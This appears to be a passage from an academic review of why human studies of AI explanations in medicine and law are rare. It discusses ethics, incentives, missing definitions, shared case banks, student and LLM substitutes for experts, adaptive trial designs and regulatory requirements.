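A researcher might reasonably hesitate to spend two years studying a model that nobody will use by the end, though we can only guess whether many do. The worry is also partly misplaced, because an experiment with fixed explanations tests how people read, which probably changes more slowly than the models do. If doctors overlook a missing test result in text from an old model, they will probably overlook it in text from a new one. The estimate of how often models omit such results does go out of date, but researchers can update it by running the new model on the same cases, without recruiting anyone.

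### Ethics and confidentiality

The most direct experiment would give wrong advice to doctors treating patients or clerks deciding real claims. No hospital could justify this, because a doctor who missed the planted error might harm a patient. Researchers can instead wait for natural errors, which requires far more cases, or use closed files, where a wrong decision has no consequences and reviewers may take less care.

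Closed files contain private information about patients and parties to lawsuits. Removing names isn't always enough, since a rare disease or an unusual dispute can identify a person, and removing more detail may delete the fact that reveals the error. Chen and colleagues found that over three quarters of clinical studies of language models used no real patient data. Privacy could explain this, but so could the simpler fact that exam questions are free and already come with answers.

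Experts may also have concerns about taking part in such studies. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks while it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, struggled to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI, and worried that their knowledge would end up in training data. When expert material ran short, the team generated more with a model and used a language model for some of the scoring. The study covers only one team in education, but a doctor who has to label hundreds of files could easily have the same complaints.

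Ethical rules do not explain why experiments on invented or published cases are rare. Spitzer and colleagues used cases that a medical journal had already published, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

### What researchers and institutions gain

Publishing habits seem to favour new techniques over tests of old ones. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of conference papers, 77% proposed a new explanation method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, which usually requires no human participants. Even researchers who know the case for human studies often don't run them. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined, 11 cited a well-known 2017 article that criticised the lack of human studies, and five of those had no human evaluation.

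These figures show what researchers publish but not why. Showing that incentives are the cause would require comparing conference acceptance rates for papers with and without human studies, or asking researchers which projects they dropped. Habits also differ between fields, with user studies more common at conferences on human-computer interaction. These habits may be changing, since 23 of Ud Din and colleagues' 51 studies appeared in 2025.

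Peer reviewers can also be as satisfied with a weak study as with a strong one. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that only asked people whether a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained obvious mistakes. Thirteen of the 128 human studies did not report how many people took part. Researchers have little reason to recruit 78 doctors if a yes-or-no question is enough to get a paper published.

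Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decision makers often have little incentive to supply evidence that people could use against them. A bank that helped researchers learn which explanations lead to successful challenges might face more challenges. The argument is convincing, but they offer no data for it, and some institutions behave otherwise. The Los Angeles court, for example, worked with researchers whose audit found defects in its rulings.

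That court, however, studied its reviewers, not the debtors. A court or hospital has good reason to want its own staff to catch errors, since a mistake can lead to an appeal or a lawsuit. It gains much less from teaching the people affected to object. This could help explain why studies of contestation are even rarer than studies of overreliance, but that too is conjecture.

### Missing definitions

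Freiesleben and colleagues think a more basic obstacle to research on contestability is that the concept has no formal definition. They contrast it with recourse, which has precise definitions and a large technical literature. They also suggest that technical researchers may be uncomfortable with legal concepts, which vary from country to country.

The comparison does not show that the definitions came first and caused the research. Recourse is also easier to study, because a program can check whether a changed application gets approved, while a test of contestation needs one person to object and another to decide. A definition may be necessary for such research, but work on reliance on AI advice shows that it isn't sufficient. Schemmer and colleagues published exact measures of reliance in 2023, and the basic idea of counting accepted errors is much older, yet few medical imaging studies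 use either.

Vague goals cause practical trouble. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve in only 11% of the papers they reviewed. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. Only 11.8% of respondents had run a user study. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and may over-represent enthusiasts.

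They consider the objection that good definitions may emerge from trial and error, as theory has followed practice in deep learning. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, and that research on explanations has no such signal. When explanations are used to check judgments, the number of errors reviewers catch would be such a signal, and researchers could start using it without first agreeing on what an explanation is.

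### Sharing the cases

A shared bank of cases is probably the remedy that would bring the most benefit for the effort. Each entry would contain a file, a verdict, the reference answer with reasons, and several explanations, some sound and some with a deliberate error at a known place. The bank would need both right and wrong verdicts. Three trained students, each labelling the same 200 debt files at 14 minutes per file, would need about 140 hours in total. Sharing the labels would save five research groups 560 hours in total and make their results comparable.

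Suh and colleagues note that people object to human studies because participants are biased and hard to sample, although the standard data sets for testing AI have the same faults. A case bank would have them too, since it would reflect the opinions of its labellers and the law of one place at one time. If it were public, its cases could end up in the training data of new models, and developers could tune their explanations to its known errors. Keeping some cases secret would prevent some of this, but outside researchers could not check those cases for mistakes.

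Seeded errors also cover only the mistakes that researchers thought of. A real model may fail in ways nobody anticipated, so the bank would need a regular supply of natural errors from systems in use, which only hospitals, courts and software companies can provide.

### Replacing the experts

Students are easier to recruit than professionals and know enough to follow a legal or medical explanation, but they may respond differently. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, medical students were more likely than physicians to be right only when the AI was right. A study with students might exaggerate overreliance, or favour an explanation that teaches beginners something experts already know. Even "clinician" studies can have this weakness. Ud Din and colleagues rate an experiment with 118 participants as the most rigorous in their review, but note that the participants were not experts.

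A sensible compromise would be to test many explanations on students and repeat the most important comparison with professionals. If the two groups rank the explanations differently, researchers should not use the students' results to choose software for a hospital.

Language models that play the reviewer cost almost nothing and are always available, but they don't measure how much explanations help human reviewers, which is the purpose of the study. When Hong and Roth compared people with models on the same task, explanations improved the people's predictions by two points and the models' by 15 to 30. A company that relied on the models would have greatly overestimated the benefit. Simulated reviewers are still useful for finding ambiguous instructions, broken links and seeded errors that are impossible to detect from the file, before experts spend time on them.

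### Spending participants more carefully

An adaptive design changes the study as results come in, following rules the researchers set beforehand. Suppose a hospital wants to compare a bare verdict with three kinds of explanation. With 39 doctors in each of four arms, it needs 156 doctors. It could instead start with 15 per arm, drop the two explanations that help doctors catch the fewest errors, and recruit 24 more doctors for each of the two remaining arms. That takes 108 doctors, almost a third fewer.

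The early results would be unreliable, however. With 15 doctors per arm and four wrong cases each, an explanation that helps doctors catch 50% of errors would, nearly one time in five, look worse than one that helps them catch 40%, so the hospital might drop the best explanation without knowing it. The explanation that is kept would also tend to look better than it is, because it would be chosen partly by luck. The final analysis has to correct for this and may need a few more doctors. An adaptive design is least suitable for rare errors, because there would be almost no data at the first check.

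### Requirements from regulators and buyers

None of these methods gives anyone a reason to run a study. Regulators could create one by requiring results from human reviewers before they approve software, and hospitals could do the same before they buy it. Suh and colleagues compare the present situation to selling a drug based on biological theory and tests on mice. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, only 8.8% of respondents named regulatory compliance as a goal of their explanations, so such a requirement would put new pressure on most of them.

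Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, recommend preregistered trials at several hospitals, under ordinary working conditions, with a shared set of outcomes that puts safety and errors first. For explanations, the shared outcomes could be as simple as four counts in each arm: right judgments accepted, right judgments rejected, wrong judgments accepted and wrong judgments rejected. A buyer could read these without training in statistics.

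A legal requirement would also have drawbacks. Small companies might be unable to afford it, and large ones could design explanations that pass the test but help with little else. Software also changes too often to repeat a study with 78 doctors after every update. A regulator could ask companies to rerun each new version on a fixed set of cases, and require new human participants only when the explanations change form or the model starts to make different kinds of mistakes. Someone would have to decide what counts as a different kind of mistake, and the company selling the software would have a financial stake in that decision.

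Buyers can act faster than legislators, and a group of hospitals could split the cost of one study. But buyers may not know that the evidence is missing. Only 12 of Ud Din and colleagues' 51 studies appeared in journals aimed mainly at practising clinicians. A hospital that sees only a vendor's satisfaction scores has no particular reason to ask how many wrong diagnoses its doctors would accept.
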